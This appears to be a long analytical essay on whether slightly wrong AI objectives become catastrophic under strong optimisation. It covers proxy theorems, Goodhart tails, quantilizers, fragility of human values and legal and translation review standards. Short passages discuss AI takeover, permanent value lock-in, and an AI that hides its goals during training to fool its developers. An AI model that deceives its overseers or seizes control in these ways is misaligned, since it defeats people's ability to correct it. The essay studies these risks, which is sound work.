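A function g is η-catastrophic for f if the average of f ends up at or below η as k grows, whichever optimiser the agent uses and whatever the starting probabilities. η (eta) must be below the best value of f. If η is the worst value of f, g is called catastrophic. This definition is demanding enough to exclude a proxy that gives its top score to both the best and the worst state, because some optimisers would settle on the best one.

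Cross and colleagues answer Neth by considering a "tradeoff proxy", a function g that strictly increases with every attribute people care about but may trade the attributes off differently than people do. Optimizing such a proxy always leads to the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise unless another falls. Cross and colleagues prove that, if the attributes are bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some point on the frontier is worth η or less to humans.

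In the old man's case, the frontier consists of all the ways to use the full 16 hours. The worst points on it give every hour to safety or every hour to company, and both are worth 4. The proxy 2s + c leads to the all-safety point. It counts company as good, but always counts an hour of safety as twice as good, so he gets no company, just as when the proxy omitted it. Still, no tradeoff proxy can do worse than 4. A week without any care is worth 0, but it isn't on the frontier.

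Including all the attributes therefore limits the damage, by an amount that depends on how bad outcomes on the frontier can be. A fully catastrophic tradeoff proxy needs an unusual set of possibilities, in which one state is better than another on some attributes and worse on others. Cross and colleagues think this is possible but not very natural. Their more ordinary example is a restaurant agent that values the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Some tradeoff proxy will make it serve as many meals as it can, regardless of satisfaction.

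### One wrong case among many

Another way to test an agent is to count how often its judgements differ from people's. In Cross and colleagues' example, an agent controls two switches where two trains approach a junction. People most want both trains to go straight. If one train turns, it causes a delay, and if both turn, they crash. The agent's values match people's except for the crash.

| What the trains do | Human value | Agent's value |
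|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent disagrees with people about one of the four states, and a strong enough optimiser will choose that state. The next table shows the average human value of the Boltzmann optimiser's result, first with the human values, then with the faulty ones. The last column also uses the faulty values, but gives the crash a starting probability of 1 in 10,000 and splits the rest equally among the other three states.

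| Power k | Human values, equal start | Faulty values, equal start | Faulty values, crash rare at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

When the crash is rare at first, the faulty agent does well for a long time. At k = 10, it does as well as an agent with the right values. More power then makes the crash likely, and at k = 100 it happens 87% of the time.

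In the general version, the world has a finite number of states, N, and all values lie between 0 and 1. Training guarantees that f and g differ on at most a share β of the states. If people rate no state as a perfect 1, a catastrophic proxy can meet this guarantee whenever β is at least 1/N, enough to allow one error. With four states, that is an error rate of 25%. With ten switches there are 1,024 states, so an agent that agreed with people on 99.9% of them could still prefer the worst one. Any β below 1/N would allow no errors.

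When some states are perfect, a proxy needs more errors to be catastrophic. If P states are perfect and people use at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy exists only when β is at least (P + 1)/N. An optimiser might settle on any state with the top score, so the proxy must score every perfect state too low and the worst state too high. If people rated the straight route 1.0 instead of 0.9, a catastrophic proxy for the railway agent would need errors on two of the four states. With fewer errors, an agent could still do great harm under some optimisers, because the theorem only rules out proxies that are catastrophic under all of them.

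Cross and colleagues then consider a continuous world, described by numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms. The value functions are also continuous, and each reaches 0 somewhere and 1 somewhere else. The test now tolerates small errors, requiring only that f and g differ by more than α with a probability below β for states sampled from some probability density. For any f, however small α and β are, a catastrophic proxy exists.

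One way to build such a proxy is to trim the highest and lowest values of f by less than the tolerance α, then add a narrow spike that rises to 1 at a state where f is 0. Because of the trimming, no other state reaches 1. The proxy also has to reach 0 somewhere, so a second narrow spike points downwards at another state. If the spikes are thin enough, the probability that the researchers' samples land on them is below β. A powerful agent will still end up at the tip of the first spike, where human value is 0.

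This sounds contrived, and Cross and colleagues say that their proxy isn't particularly natural. But in a complicated world, the faulty region can be wide in every direction and still be tiny. A region that spans half of the range in each of 100 dimensions takes up less than one part in 10³⁰ of the space, so someone who sampled states evenly would almost certainly never find it.

These results show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues would like to estimate how likely that is, perhaps by assuming that training favours simple functions. But simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it, as it did for Armstrong and Mindermann, and by changing the language we can make any particular function as probable or improbable as we like.

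Cross and colleagues take their results as a reason to limit optimisation instead of relying only on training, and they suggest using quantilizers. On the ten-switch railway, a maximiser would always pick the one overrated crash, while a quantilizer that chose at random from the best-scoring tenth of the states would pick it about 1% of the time.

### Small errors everywhere

The result is completely different if no error is large. Suppose that f and g never differ by more than ε in any state. Let x be the best state by f, and let y be the state that the agent chooses because it has the highest g. Then

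f(y) ≥ g(y) − ε ≥ g(x) − ε ≥ f(x) − 2ε.

The first and last steps use the limit on the errors, and the middle one uses the agent's preference for y over x. So perfect optimisation of g loses at most 2ε, regardless of the number of states or the agent's power.

Suppose the railway agent can be wrong by up to 0.1 about any state. The straight route is worth 0.9 and the turn by train 2 is worth 0.7, so at worst the agent rates both at 0.8. It might then choose the turn, and people would lose 0.2. It can't choose the crash, which it would score at 0.1 at most. The crash becomes possible only if the maximum error is at least 0.45.

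An agent with an error of 0.1 in every state can thus be much safer than one that is nearly always exactly right. On the ten-switch railway, suppose the second agent's only mistake is to score a worthless state at 1.0. Its average error is about 0.001, a hundred times smaller than the first agent's, but it still chooses the crash. As with the approximation W, the failure comes from a large error in one place, not from small errors spread evenly.

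One of Carlsmith's readers drew the same lesson, describing the danger as a problem of generalisation rather than approximation. A proxy may fit well in the situations where people built it and not at all elsewhere. If "slightly different" means close in every possible state, and the differences are small compared with the gap between a good future and a bad one, then the fragility claim as Carlsmith defines it is false. If it means agreeing in nearly all states, or in all the familiar ones, then even a very slight difference can be ruinous.

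The bound is useful only if someone can establish it. In *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of the same research, Cross accepts that a limit on the largest gap would exclude the worst proxies, but she doubts that anyone could guarantee it, because a change in one small region can greatly increase the largest gap. Designers can estimate the average error from a sample, but to determine the largest error they also need to know something about how the error behaves between the points they checked.

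### When extreme scores are mostly error

The question also has a statistical version. Suppose a measure M equals the true goal G plus an error, and we keep only the options with the highest M. An option with an extremely high M must have a large G or a large error, and which is more likely depends on their tails. A quantity has a light tail if extreme values are vanishingly rare, as with people's heights, and a heavy tail if they occur occasionally, as with the sizes of cities.

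In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) work through several combinations of goal and error, at first assuming the two are independent. They check whether the measure M still predicts the goal G among the top-scoring options, where Goodhart's law would appear.

If both follow normal distributions, M keeps some predictive power for a very long time. By their rough formula, with an overall correlation of 0.99 between M and G, we could select the best of 50 billion options before M became nearly useless. If the goal has limits and the error has an exponential distribution, optimisation helps until the goal reaches a plateau. After that, raising M is useless but harmless.

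A sufficiently heavy-tailed error can make further optimisation harmful. When the goal has limits and the error follows a power law, selecting more strictly on the measure M raises the average goal at first, then lowers it sharply. If M and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, keeping less than the top 14% of options can be counterproductive. To keep only the top 1% safely, we would need a correlation of about 0.99995. But if the goal has the heavier tail, M becomes an excellent guide to the very best options.

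In the harmful case, where continuing is worse than stopping earlier, the goal's value falls back towards its average for an option picked at random, not towards its minimum. Whether that is ruinous depends on what a random option is like. A random research proposal may be tolerable, but a random arrangement of the universe would almost certainly contain no people.

Much worse results are possible if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has an average of zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but a heavier tail where the goal is lower. As we select for higher M, the average value of the goal falls without limit. Checking the error's average and variance would not reveal the problem.

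El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a simple recommender system whose suggestions gradually shift a user's tastes. The measure standing in for the goal had the user's original taste right but underestimated how much the suggestions would change it. Across 100,000 settings of the system, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest measure, 61,099, scored 986 on the goal, while the best setting scored 56,539. They don't offer this as compelling evidence about real systems, but the same kind of error could affect a value learner that changes the people it learns from.

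Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and distinguish four outcomes of strong optimisation.

| Outcome | What happens as the measure rises |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The measure still predicts the goal, and the goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The measure stops predicting the goal, but the goal still approaches its maximum |
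| Weak | The average goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The average goal falls to its minimum |

"Strong" means something worse here than in the earlier paper, where it meant that the measure and the goal moved in opposite directions among the top options. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that if the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the outcome is benign, even when the two depend on each other. For example, if they are independent and the error has a quarter of the goal's variance, options that score above a high threshold m have an average goal of about 0.8m. The measure becomes a poor way to rank the top options, but choosing by it still raises the average goal.

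They also give an example of the strong outcome, in which the goal is never below zero and a low goal makes a large error more likely. Selecting for a high measure therefore favors large errors and low goals. Heavier tails are not always worse in this example. When the threshold is ten times the smallest possible error, the average goal is about 0.01 for one power-law error and about 0.001 for another with a lighter tail. The average goal depends on how the error and the goal are related, as well as on the tail.

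Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the strong outcome is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, because developers can't state exactly what they want, training doesn't exactly achieve what they state, and the outcome is favourable only if the resulting errors meet narrow conditions. They also argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so developers need a principled limit on optimisation.

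The claim about the default goes beyond the theorems, which show what follows from each kind of error but not which kind real systems make. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical work on how common heavy tails are in practice. The claim about the breaking point seems better supported. On the railway where the crash was rare at first, the agent's average result was 0.87 at k = 10 and 0.86 at k = 50, which would have given an observer little reason to expect 0.12 at k = 100.

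## Whether that case defeats good-enough standards for constructed values

The theorems about fragility compare two functions, f for what people value and g for what the agent optimises. Cross and colleagues prove their results for a wide range of functions in the place of f, so f could be one synthesis of a person's values and g another. A system that strongly optimises g may then bring about the worst possible outcome according to f, even if the two syntheses agree about almost everything.

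### Two syntheses in place of a truth and an error

The railway agent that preferred a crash was plainly mistaken, but in some conflicts neither side is. Classical utilitarians want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, while negative utilitarians want only as little suffering as possible. Both would cure a painful disease. With unlimited power, however, the classical utilitarian might fill the universe with bliss, and the negative utilitarian might remove all sentient life from it. If someone is drawn to both views and can't say how to weigh them, designers have two possible syntheses of that person's values and no grounds for calling either one mistaken.

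Optimising one set of values may lead to an outcome that is bad under the other, without the reverse being true. In the railway example, an agent that optimised the human values would send both trains straight, which scores 0.9 under the faulty values too. An agent that optimised the faulty values would cause the crash, which scores 0 under the human values. If both sets of values were reasonable syntheses, a learner that maximised just one of them might cause the crash, but a learner that looked for an option worth at least 0.8 under both would send the trains straight.

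So the theorems are a problem for a learner that settles on one synthesis and maximises it. A learner that looks for options that do well under every synthesis avoids the problem wherever such options exist. The two utilitarians have many such options while there are diseases to cure, but there may be none once a system can rearrange the universe.

Calling two syntheses "slightly different" also requires a common scale, which Cross and colleagues assume in their finite model. Without one, a function that halved all of f's scores would differ from f on nearly every state while representing exactly the same preferences. For constructed syntheses, designers have to choose the scale, so they partly decide whether two syntheses are close enough for either to be safe when judged by the other.

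### Fragility between people

Carlsmith points out that the usual argument for fragility sets no minimum on how much two sets of values must differ before it applies, so it should apply to human beings too. Yudkowsky's examples of ruined futures include one that repeats the best experience forever and one where people enjoy experiences of things that aren't real. Carlsmith has friends who would accept such futures. If they still would after reflection, by Yudkowsky's standards they would be about as bad at ruling the universe as an AI that wanted only paperclips. Even classical utilitarians might settle on slightly different definitions of the best pleasure, and each would then see the universes the others created as full of the wrong thing.

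Carlsmith says nobody has defended the strong and convenient hypothesis that most people would reach similar values if they reflected for long enough. Pessimists about AI often argue that an AI reflecting on its messy goals could end up with almost any values, because its only constraint is consistency. If there are no moral facts to find, the same is true of people, who also start with messy goals, though their starting goals are more similar to one another.

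Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether humanity would deliberately steer towards an excellent future, gives reasons to expect people's values to diverge. People now agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy largely because these help with almost any goal. As technology improves, people will be able to pursue their final goals more directly. For example, a life optimised for pleasure might become undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences left, which would be a poor life for someone who thinks well-being means getting what one wants. The essay also compares moral reflection to two people walking from the same spot, who will still be close together after ten metres whichever way they go, but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

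That analogy assumes that nothing pulls the walkers towards the same place. The essay's evidence about present agreement is firmer. Some of that agreement comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church, for example, gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

Carlsmith also applies the argument to a single person over time. Reading a book, falling in love or even having indigestion might change someone's values a little. If any small change is ruinous under strong optimisation, that person should want to take over the universe now, before their later self can spoil it. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, but he thinks the assumptions behind the fear of slightly misaligned AI lead towards it.

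### Whether the argument proves too much

Most of us don't think that our neighbours, or we ourselves next year, would cause a disaster if given enough power. One of Carlsmith's readers based an objection on this, arguing that if adding powerful beings with different values always made things worse for us, ordinary population growth would be bad for us too. The reader doubted that a world of 800 million people would be better for its inhabitants than a world of 8 billion. Another reader answered that people's concerns overlap in ordinary life, where almost nobody wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, but that Carlsmith was considering what happens when one person gains total control.

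The answer seems right, and it shows that the most important assumption is that an agent becomes a dictator and then optimises as hard as it can. Carlsmith himself traces much of the problem to this assumption. Human societies have never depended on everyone having the same values. They rely partly on laws, rivals and limited terms of office, so people's values are never tested with unlimited power. Carlsmith doesn't think a balance of power is enough by itself, since a world divided among AIs that want staples and AIs that want drawing pins might have no room for people. Those who care about people would need enough power to protect what they value.

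The argument also fails to support exactness, which critics of good-enough standards usually want. If small differences between people's values are ruinous, an exact copy of one woman's values would be ruinous for everyone else, and perhaps for the woman herself after she has changed a little. If her values are constructed, there is no complete original to copy. Exactness is therefore no safer than adequacy. The argument does defeat any standard, good-enough or exact, that allows one system to optimise without limit for an approved synthesis. This objection applies to Armstrong's hope that a maximiser of the approximation V would choose a world that U also ranks highly.

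### Whether learning would produce the ruinous errors

A learner can depart from a given synthesis because it follows a different reasonable synthesis or because it has learned badly. The theorems about narrow spikes in a value function mostly concern bad learning, and they show only that disastrous errors are possible.

Katja Grace, who researches the risks of AI, doubts that such errors are likely. She points out that the familiar examples leave out something enormous, such as boredom or consciousness. People make that kind of mistake when they write a description by hand, as they might forget to mention nostrils when describing a face. Software that learns from photographs makes different mistakes, and almost none of the computer-generated faces on one website lack a nose. She expects learned values to be slightly off in the same way, with all the main features present.

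The comparison works for a system that produces typical examples, but it is much less reassuring for a maximiser. The portrait software samples something like an ordinary face. When researchers instead adjust a picture to make part of an image-recognition network respond as strongly as possible, they tend to get noise and strange repeating patterns. A value learner that searched for the highest-scoring universe would be doing this same kind of optimisation.

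Grace also questions the assumption that an AI takes over suddenly and makes its values permanent. If it gradually becomes a large part of the economy, people can keep changing it, and the outcome depends on whether its influence grows faster than they can correct its faults. Companies and political movements already pursue goals that differ from most people's, and laws and social pressure restrain them. She doesn't think it's obvious that imperfect AI would make this situation worse. Even if its values did become permanent, people might see the result as a wonderful utopia, though not the best one they could have designed.

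Her optimism requires the AI to have learned roughly the right values. One reader objected that we have no reason to expect this of an AI that only pretends to share its developers' goals during training, because training no longer corrects the goals it hides. That seems correct, but such an AI would already have failed any good-enough standard by a wide margin, and the difficulty is detecting that it has.

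Two other researchers, John Wentworth and Rohin Shah, disagreed about this. Shah expected that with richer data, software would learn roughly the human concept of a tree. Wentworth agreed about trees but not about values, and he thought a prediction of success was of little use without a way to check it. He compared it to designing the world's largest bridge by extrapolating from smaller ones instead of simulating the new design. With constructed values, designers have no finished human concept to check the learner against, but they can still test whether its choices meet the minimum standard.

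Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thinks people debating whether value is fragile have asked an incomplete question. Fragility measures sensitivity, so anyone who calls value fragile has to specify what changes and what happens afterwards. Altering the goal of an unlimited maximiser is different from altering the training of an ordinary learning agent. The same flawed goal may do great damage in a maximiser and little in a system that optimises mildly. People who imagine a sudden takeover and people who imagine a gradual one can give opposite answers even if they agree about values.

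For constructed values, the relevant changes are the designers' free choices, such as how much the week after the burglary should count. The theorems about spikes have little bearing on these choices, because no reasonable synthesis of the old man's wishes is likely to give its top score to the worst state, though a badly trained model of one might. The theorem about trade-offs does apply. Two syntheses can include the same attributes but weigh them differently, and Cross and colleagues show that this difference alone can be enough for a partial catastrophe. Some weighting would lead a strong optimiser to the point on the Pareto frontier that the other synthesis scores lowest. How much harm the designers' choices can do therefore depends on how low that score is.

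Turner also doubts that a capable agent has to search for whatever scores highest by its own measure. He imagines two children. The first wants his mother to judge that he is working hard, so he gains from anything that fools her. The second wants to work hard, so he has no motive to fool anyone. His idea of hard work doesn't have to be perfect. A system designed to maximise the score of a synthesis resembles the first child. Turner describes agents like the second child persuasively, but he admits that he doesn't yet have satisfactory pseudocode for one.

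### Choosing among the better ordinary options

A quantilizer is a more definite proposal for limiting optimisation. Cross and colleagues credit the idea to a 2016 paper by Jessica Taylor. It works in three steps:

1. Designers specify a range of ordinary options and how likely each one is, for example by recording what competent people do in similar situations.
2. The system ranks these options by its own scores and keeps the top fraction q.
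3. It chooses at random from those, in proportion to how likely they were at the start.

Keeping only the top fraction q of options multiplies the probability of each remaining option by 1/q and gives the others a probability of zero. So if a share p of ordinary options is disastrous, the risk of choosing a disaster can't exceed p/q, however wrong the scores are. If one ordinary option in a million is disastrous and q is 0.01, the risk is at most 1 in 10,000 per choice. It reaches that level only if the system ranks every disastrous option in the top hundredth.

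The guarantee applies to one choice at a time. Over 10,000 choices, the limit allows one disaster on average, which means about a 63% chance of at least one if the choices are independent.

| Fraction kept (q) | Average rank of the chosen option | Highest risk per choice | Most disasters to expect in 10,000 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitate ordinary behaviour) | 50th percentile | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 |
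| 0.1 | 95th percentile | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 99.5th percentile | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 99.95th percentile | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |

Treating all 10,000 choices as a single plan doesn't help. About 1% of ordinary plans of that length would contain a disaster, and a faulty score could fill the top 1% almost entirely with those plans.

The bound is useful for constructed values because it doesn't require anyone to identify the true f. Each synthesis has its own list of disasters, and the bound applies to all the lists at once. Suppose there are ten syntheses, each with a different one-in-a-million set of ordinary options on its list. With q at 0.01, the chance of choosing an option on any of the lists is at most 1 in 1,000, whichever synthesis the system used to rank the options. The ranking also needs no common scale, since only the order matters.

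This safety depends on ordinary behaviour being safe. To be 95% confident that at most one ordinary option in a million is disastrous, designers would need about three million examples without a disaster. For choices that nobody has made before, they would have no examples. Also, an option that is harmless when one person takes it may be disastrous when a million copies of a system take it together.

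Restraint has drawbacks too. A quantilizer restricted to what doctors ordinarily do is unlikely to find a cure that no doctor would think of. It also doesn't protect anyone from a rival's maximiser. Carlsmith wonders whether people who had solved the problem of AI takeover would want mild optimisation for themselves, since a less optimised future sounds like a worse one. People who are unsure of their values, or who expect to revise them, still have a reason to want it.

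### Values that leave room for others

Some values can survive strong optimisation because they are easy to satisfy. Suppose that 300 of the 1,024 settings of the ten-switch railway are acceptable, and that the agent scores each of these 1 and every other setting 0. If it mistakenly gives a score of 1 to a setting that causes a crash, it has no reason to prefer that setting to the 300 acceptable ones, and choosing at random among the 301 would cause a crash one time in 301. If the agent's scores instead distinguished good settings from better ones, and it mistakenly scored the crash setting highest, it would choose that setting every time.

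Suffering-focused values are easy to satisfy in another way. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering would be fairly content with a universe of paperclips, staples or bare rock if nothing in it suffered. People who wanted to live in that universe would object, so a value that is safe from other people's optimisation may still be dangerous to those people.

Values can also include a concern for what others want. Carlsmith thinks this "niceness" could easily make fragility false between two agents, because the one with power would then also promote the other's values. A reader made the same point about the tendency of similar values to diverge at the extremes, arguing that they can't diverge if one agent's values refer to the other's.

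How much protection this gives depends on whether the powerful agent values extra resources less as it gets more of them. Suppose an AI divides all available resources between its project and a human community, and cares about the community one hundredth as much as about the project. If the value of each share rises in proportion to its size, the AI gives everything to its project. If each share has diminishing returns, so that its value is the logarithm of its size, the AI maximises log(1 − x) + 0.01 log(x), where x is the community's share, and the best x is 0.01/1.01, or about 1%. One per cent of a galaxy would be generous for people who want good lives for themselves and their grandchildren, but people who want as many good lives as possible would lose 99% of what they care about.

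Another reader goes further with an example in which nobody is kind. Everyone wants plenty of tasty food and doesn't care if others starve. Each person would be a terrible dictator by everyone else's standards, but they can all agree to build an AI that feeds everybody. A person's values don't have to control the AI, as long as it takes them into account.

Carlsmith adds that the agent with power must know how to be nice effectively and must not mix in its own ideas of what is good for the other. An AI that cares about the old man still has to construct his values from evidence. But its errors matter less if he controls some resources himself, because he can use them to correct what the AI gets wrong.

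### A floor and a ceiling

A disaster floor is the worst outcome people should have to accept, and the ceiling is the best outcome they could have reached. Proponents of fragility arguments often show that a slightly wrong goal misses nearly all the possible value, then call the result a catastrophe, as if falling far short of the ceiling meant falling below the floor.

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that most futures that look good fall far short of the best feasible one. It gives extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future, defined as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, a value of 1. It calls a future mostly great if its value is at least 0.5. A future is worth less than 0.5 if a gamble with even chances of the best feasible future and extinction would be better than having that future for certain.

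A view is "fussy" if only a narrow range of futures is mostly great on that view, and "easygoing" if a wide range is. Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a common-sense utopia of a hundred billion very happy people who are free to live as they like, at peace, with nature restored and hardly any animal suffering. They argue that on most plausible views this future may lose most of the value that people could have achieved, even though it looks like an obvious success.

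One reason is that a single mistake can spoil an otherwise excellent future. People might treat conscious software as property, or fill the universe with blissful minds when knowledge and friendship also matter. They might keep the population small when more happy lives would be better. In one simple model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile, which counts as the best feasible future in this model, is worth about 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures reach half that value.

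Most of this result comes from multiplying the factors. If the value of the future were the average of the same five factors, the 99.9th percentile would be about 0.87, and about 69% of futures would reach half of that. Moorhouse and MacAskill defend multiplication by pointing to lives that go well in every respect except for severe depression or chronic pain. The example is persuasive about pain but less so about population size, since the happiness of a hundred billion people doesn't seem to shrink because there could have been more of them.

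Their more systematic argument sorts views by how value grows with resources. If value grows in proportion to resources, a society that filled our galaxy with flourishing lives would achieve about one part in 20 billion of what was possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If the value of the whole universe has an upper limit, humanity's contribution is probably such a small part of the total that its value still grows almost in proportion to resources. If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, the view may be easygoing, but only if it adds up goods and bads before applying the limit. They find that version implausible because it implies that adding one common-sense utopia to a future with a million galaxies of good and a million of bad could turn it from worthless to mostly great.

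Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that their conclusion is hard to believe. It implies that we should prefer a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction to many futures that would be wonderful in absolute terms. On views where value grows in proportion to resources, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is also better than the certainty of the common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill set aside views on which some prospects can't be compared, and they don't rule out that some easygoing view is right.

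A further objection applies if values are constructed. Most people have preferences about their families, their towns and perhaps their countries, but none about how value grows across 20 billion galaxies. A synthesis that extends those preferences in proportion to scale is fussy, while one that lets them level off may be easygoing. Unless the person's meta-preferences favour one of these, nothing about the person decides between them. Someone firmly committed to helping as many others as possible may well have a meta-preference for the first, and fussiness would then be a fair reading of their values.

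Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss a similar choice under uncertainty between moral views. Their cautious option has a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. Their bold option has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. When they put three utilitarian views on a common scale by matching extinction and the best feasible future, the bold option is far worse than extinction. When they match the variance of the views, the two options are nearly equal. When they compare the views in pairs, the bold option is much better.

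A floor gives the same answer on all three scales. If designers count extinction and dystopia as disasters and accept at most a 10% risk of them, the cautious option passes at 5% and the bold one fails at 30%. They would have to defend the 10% limit, which seems far too high for extinction, and at 1% neither option would pass. But they wouldn't have to settle how good eutopia is.

On some views, the floor and the ceiling are hard to separate. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe views on which the value of good things has an upper limit but the disvalue of bad things has none. A small proportion of suffering in a vast civilisation could then outweigh everything good in it, making a future that looked splendid worse than extinction. On some views in population ethics, a life is an improvement only if its well-being exceeds a critical level, so a future of happy but very short lives may likewise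 have negative value.

Someone who accepts a good-enough standard may still care how far a future falls short of the best one possible. Forethought reports that MacAskill once expected humanity, if it survives, to achieve on average under 1% of the value open to it, and that he now puts the figure at 5–10%. These are rough judgements, but even the higher figure means missing most of the possible value. One of Grace's readers worried less that imperfect AI would make the world worse than that AI might be humanity's last good chance to do better. A good-enough future keeps that chance only as long as it can still be changed.

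### When a good-enough standard survives

The fragility argument doesn't apply to the old man's week, because his carer has no extreme options. Even the worst way of using all the carer's hours is worth 4, against 5.66 for the best. A synthesis that weighs safety and company badly can make his week disappointing, but it can't ruin it.

Larger decisions can also be safe if the system stays close to options that people already know to be harmless and makes few enough choices. Suppose disasters make up one in a million ordinary options and the designers will accept a total risk of 1%. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top half of those options can then make 5,000 choices, and one that picks from the top hundredth can make 100. After that, the designers need new evidence or a way to undo mistakes. Where people can correct a system faster than it gains influence, its values can be wrong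 in many small ways without much lasting harm.

A good-enough standard fails if it approves one synthesis for a system that searches without limit and makes its results permanent. More careful work on the synthesis wouldn't fix this, because even an exact copy of one person's values could be ruinous when judged by another person's values. The exception is a learner whose scores are known to be close to those of every other reasonable synthesis in every state it could reach, but nobody knows how to show this.

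The standard also fails if its defenders promise more than a floor. On a fussy synthesis, "good enough" can't mean nearly the best, because most futures that people would gladly live in are far from the best. If one of the reasonable syntheses lets suffering count without limit, a very large future will probably fall below the floor by that synthesis. The designers must then either justify leaving that synthesis out or keep the system from building a future that large.

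## How courts, translators and other fields judge work with no single correct answer

Appeal judges, translation assessors, people who label data, psychologists and decision analysts all judge work that has no single correct answer. Each group has its own method, and there is evidence of how well some of these methods work. Most of the groups apply some form of good-enough standard to people and systems with limited power.

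### Appeal courts

When a dispute is about what the law means, appeal judges decide it afresh, which American lawyers call de novo review. But the law leaves many choices to the trial judge, such as how to punish a party that hid documents. For these, appeal judges ask only whether the trial judge abused that discretion. In Kansas, such a ruling stands if any reasonable person would agree with it (Badeker, 1992, *Wide as a Church Door, Deep as a Well*).

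The Kansas Court of Appeals' *State of Kansas v. Christopher M. McGuire* (2017) is a typical example. The question was whether a whole district attorney's office had to withdraw from a prosecution because one of its lawyers was the victim of the crime. The trial judge had decided that it didn't. The appeal judges upheld the ruling because they found no abuse of discretion. That test didn't require them to decide what they would have done themselves.

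English judges apply a similar test to government decisions. In 1995, four people whom the armed forces had dismissed for being gay challenged the ban on gay people serving. Lord Justice Simon Brown thought they clearly had the better of the argument, but he rejected their claims, with regret, because he couldn't call the policy irrational. The Court of Appeal also upheld the policy, after asking whether it was "beyond the range of responses open to a reasonable decision-maker". It added that judges should demand a stronger justification the more a decision interferes with human rights.

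In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the dismissals had violated the right to a private life. It also found that the English test was so hard to fail that judges could not properly consider whether the ban was justified. By deferring, the English judges had avoided running the armed forces, but they had also left a serious wrong in place for four years, until a court with a stricter test heard the case.

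Badeker compares successful appeals under deferential review to the whooping crane, "not extinct, but exceedingly rare". Trial judges may seldom go beyond what is reasonable, or the test may be too weak to catch them when they do, so it is hard to tell how often this kind of review catches bad decisions. Sentencing suggests the test is weak. In 1981, federal judges' sentences for the same case differed by years, but appeal courts hardly ever disturbed a sentence below the legal maximum, so a defendant given the harsher sentence would have had little chance of overturning it.

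The test is also vague. *Abuse of Discretion*, an article in the *Maine Law Review*, quotes the law professor Maurice Rosenberg, who thought that the decided cases did very little to explain the idea. Judges also sometimes confuse the two kinds of review. In *Shirley Adams v. Graceland Care Center of Oxford, LLC*, a higher court found that an appeal court had apparently used fresh review on a question that called for deference.

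Designers could still borrow the division between the two. Someone reviewing the plan for the old man who is afraid of falling would check afresh whether two of his medicines interact and whether the plan falls below the disaster floor. The reviewer would ask only whether a reasonable person could have weighed his independence against his fear the way the plan does.

Deference makes sense in court partly because the trial judge heard the witnesses and the appeal judges have only a transcript. Similarly, a learner that has studied the old man for a year has more information about him than its reviewer does. But people have reasons to trust a judge's training and impartiality that don't carry over to software. Reviewing decisions one at a time would also miss a problem with Steiner's AI, which settles every evenly balanced moral question in favor of more paperclips. Each decision would pass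 because some reasonable person would accept it.

### Machine translation

A sentence can have dozens of good translations, so researchers can't mark a machine's output against an answer key. An early automatic method, BLEU, counts how many of the machine's words and short phrases also appear in a human translation, called a reference. Suppose the reference is "They postponed the meeting until Friday." A correct machine translation, "They put off the meeting until Friday", shares five of its seven words with the reference, or 71%. A wrong one, "They postponed the meeting until Monday", shares five of six, or 83%.

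A second reference, "The committee put off the meeting until Friday", fixes this. All seven words of the correct translation now have a match, while the wrong one still scores 83%. BLEU also counts runs of two, three and four words and penalises output that is too short, but extra references help in the same way. However, each reference costs money, and nobody can afford one for every good translation.

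In 2025 the organisers of WMT, an annual conference that runs translation competitions, ran BLEU with one reference translation to match against. Professional translators had written the references from scratch, but *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that some were poor. Human assessors ranked the reference alone at the top in five language pairs, but between 9th and 11th of 19 for English to Russian and between 11th and 13th for English to Chinese. Scores based on matching the reference agreed with people much less in the language pairs where the reference was weak.

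Under a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics, human assessors judge a translation by marking each error and grading how serious it is. A minor error generally takes 1 point off the score and a major error takes off 5, so a translation with four minor errors scores −4 and beats one with a single major error. Any number of different translations can have no errors and share the top score of 0, so the assessors never have to decide which of them is right.

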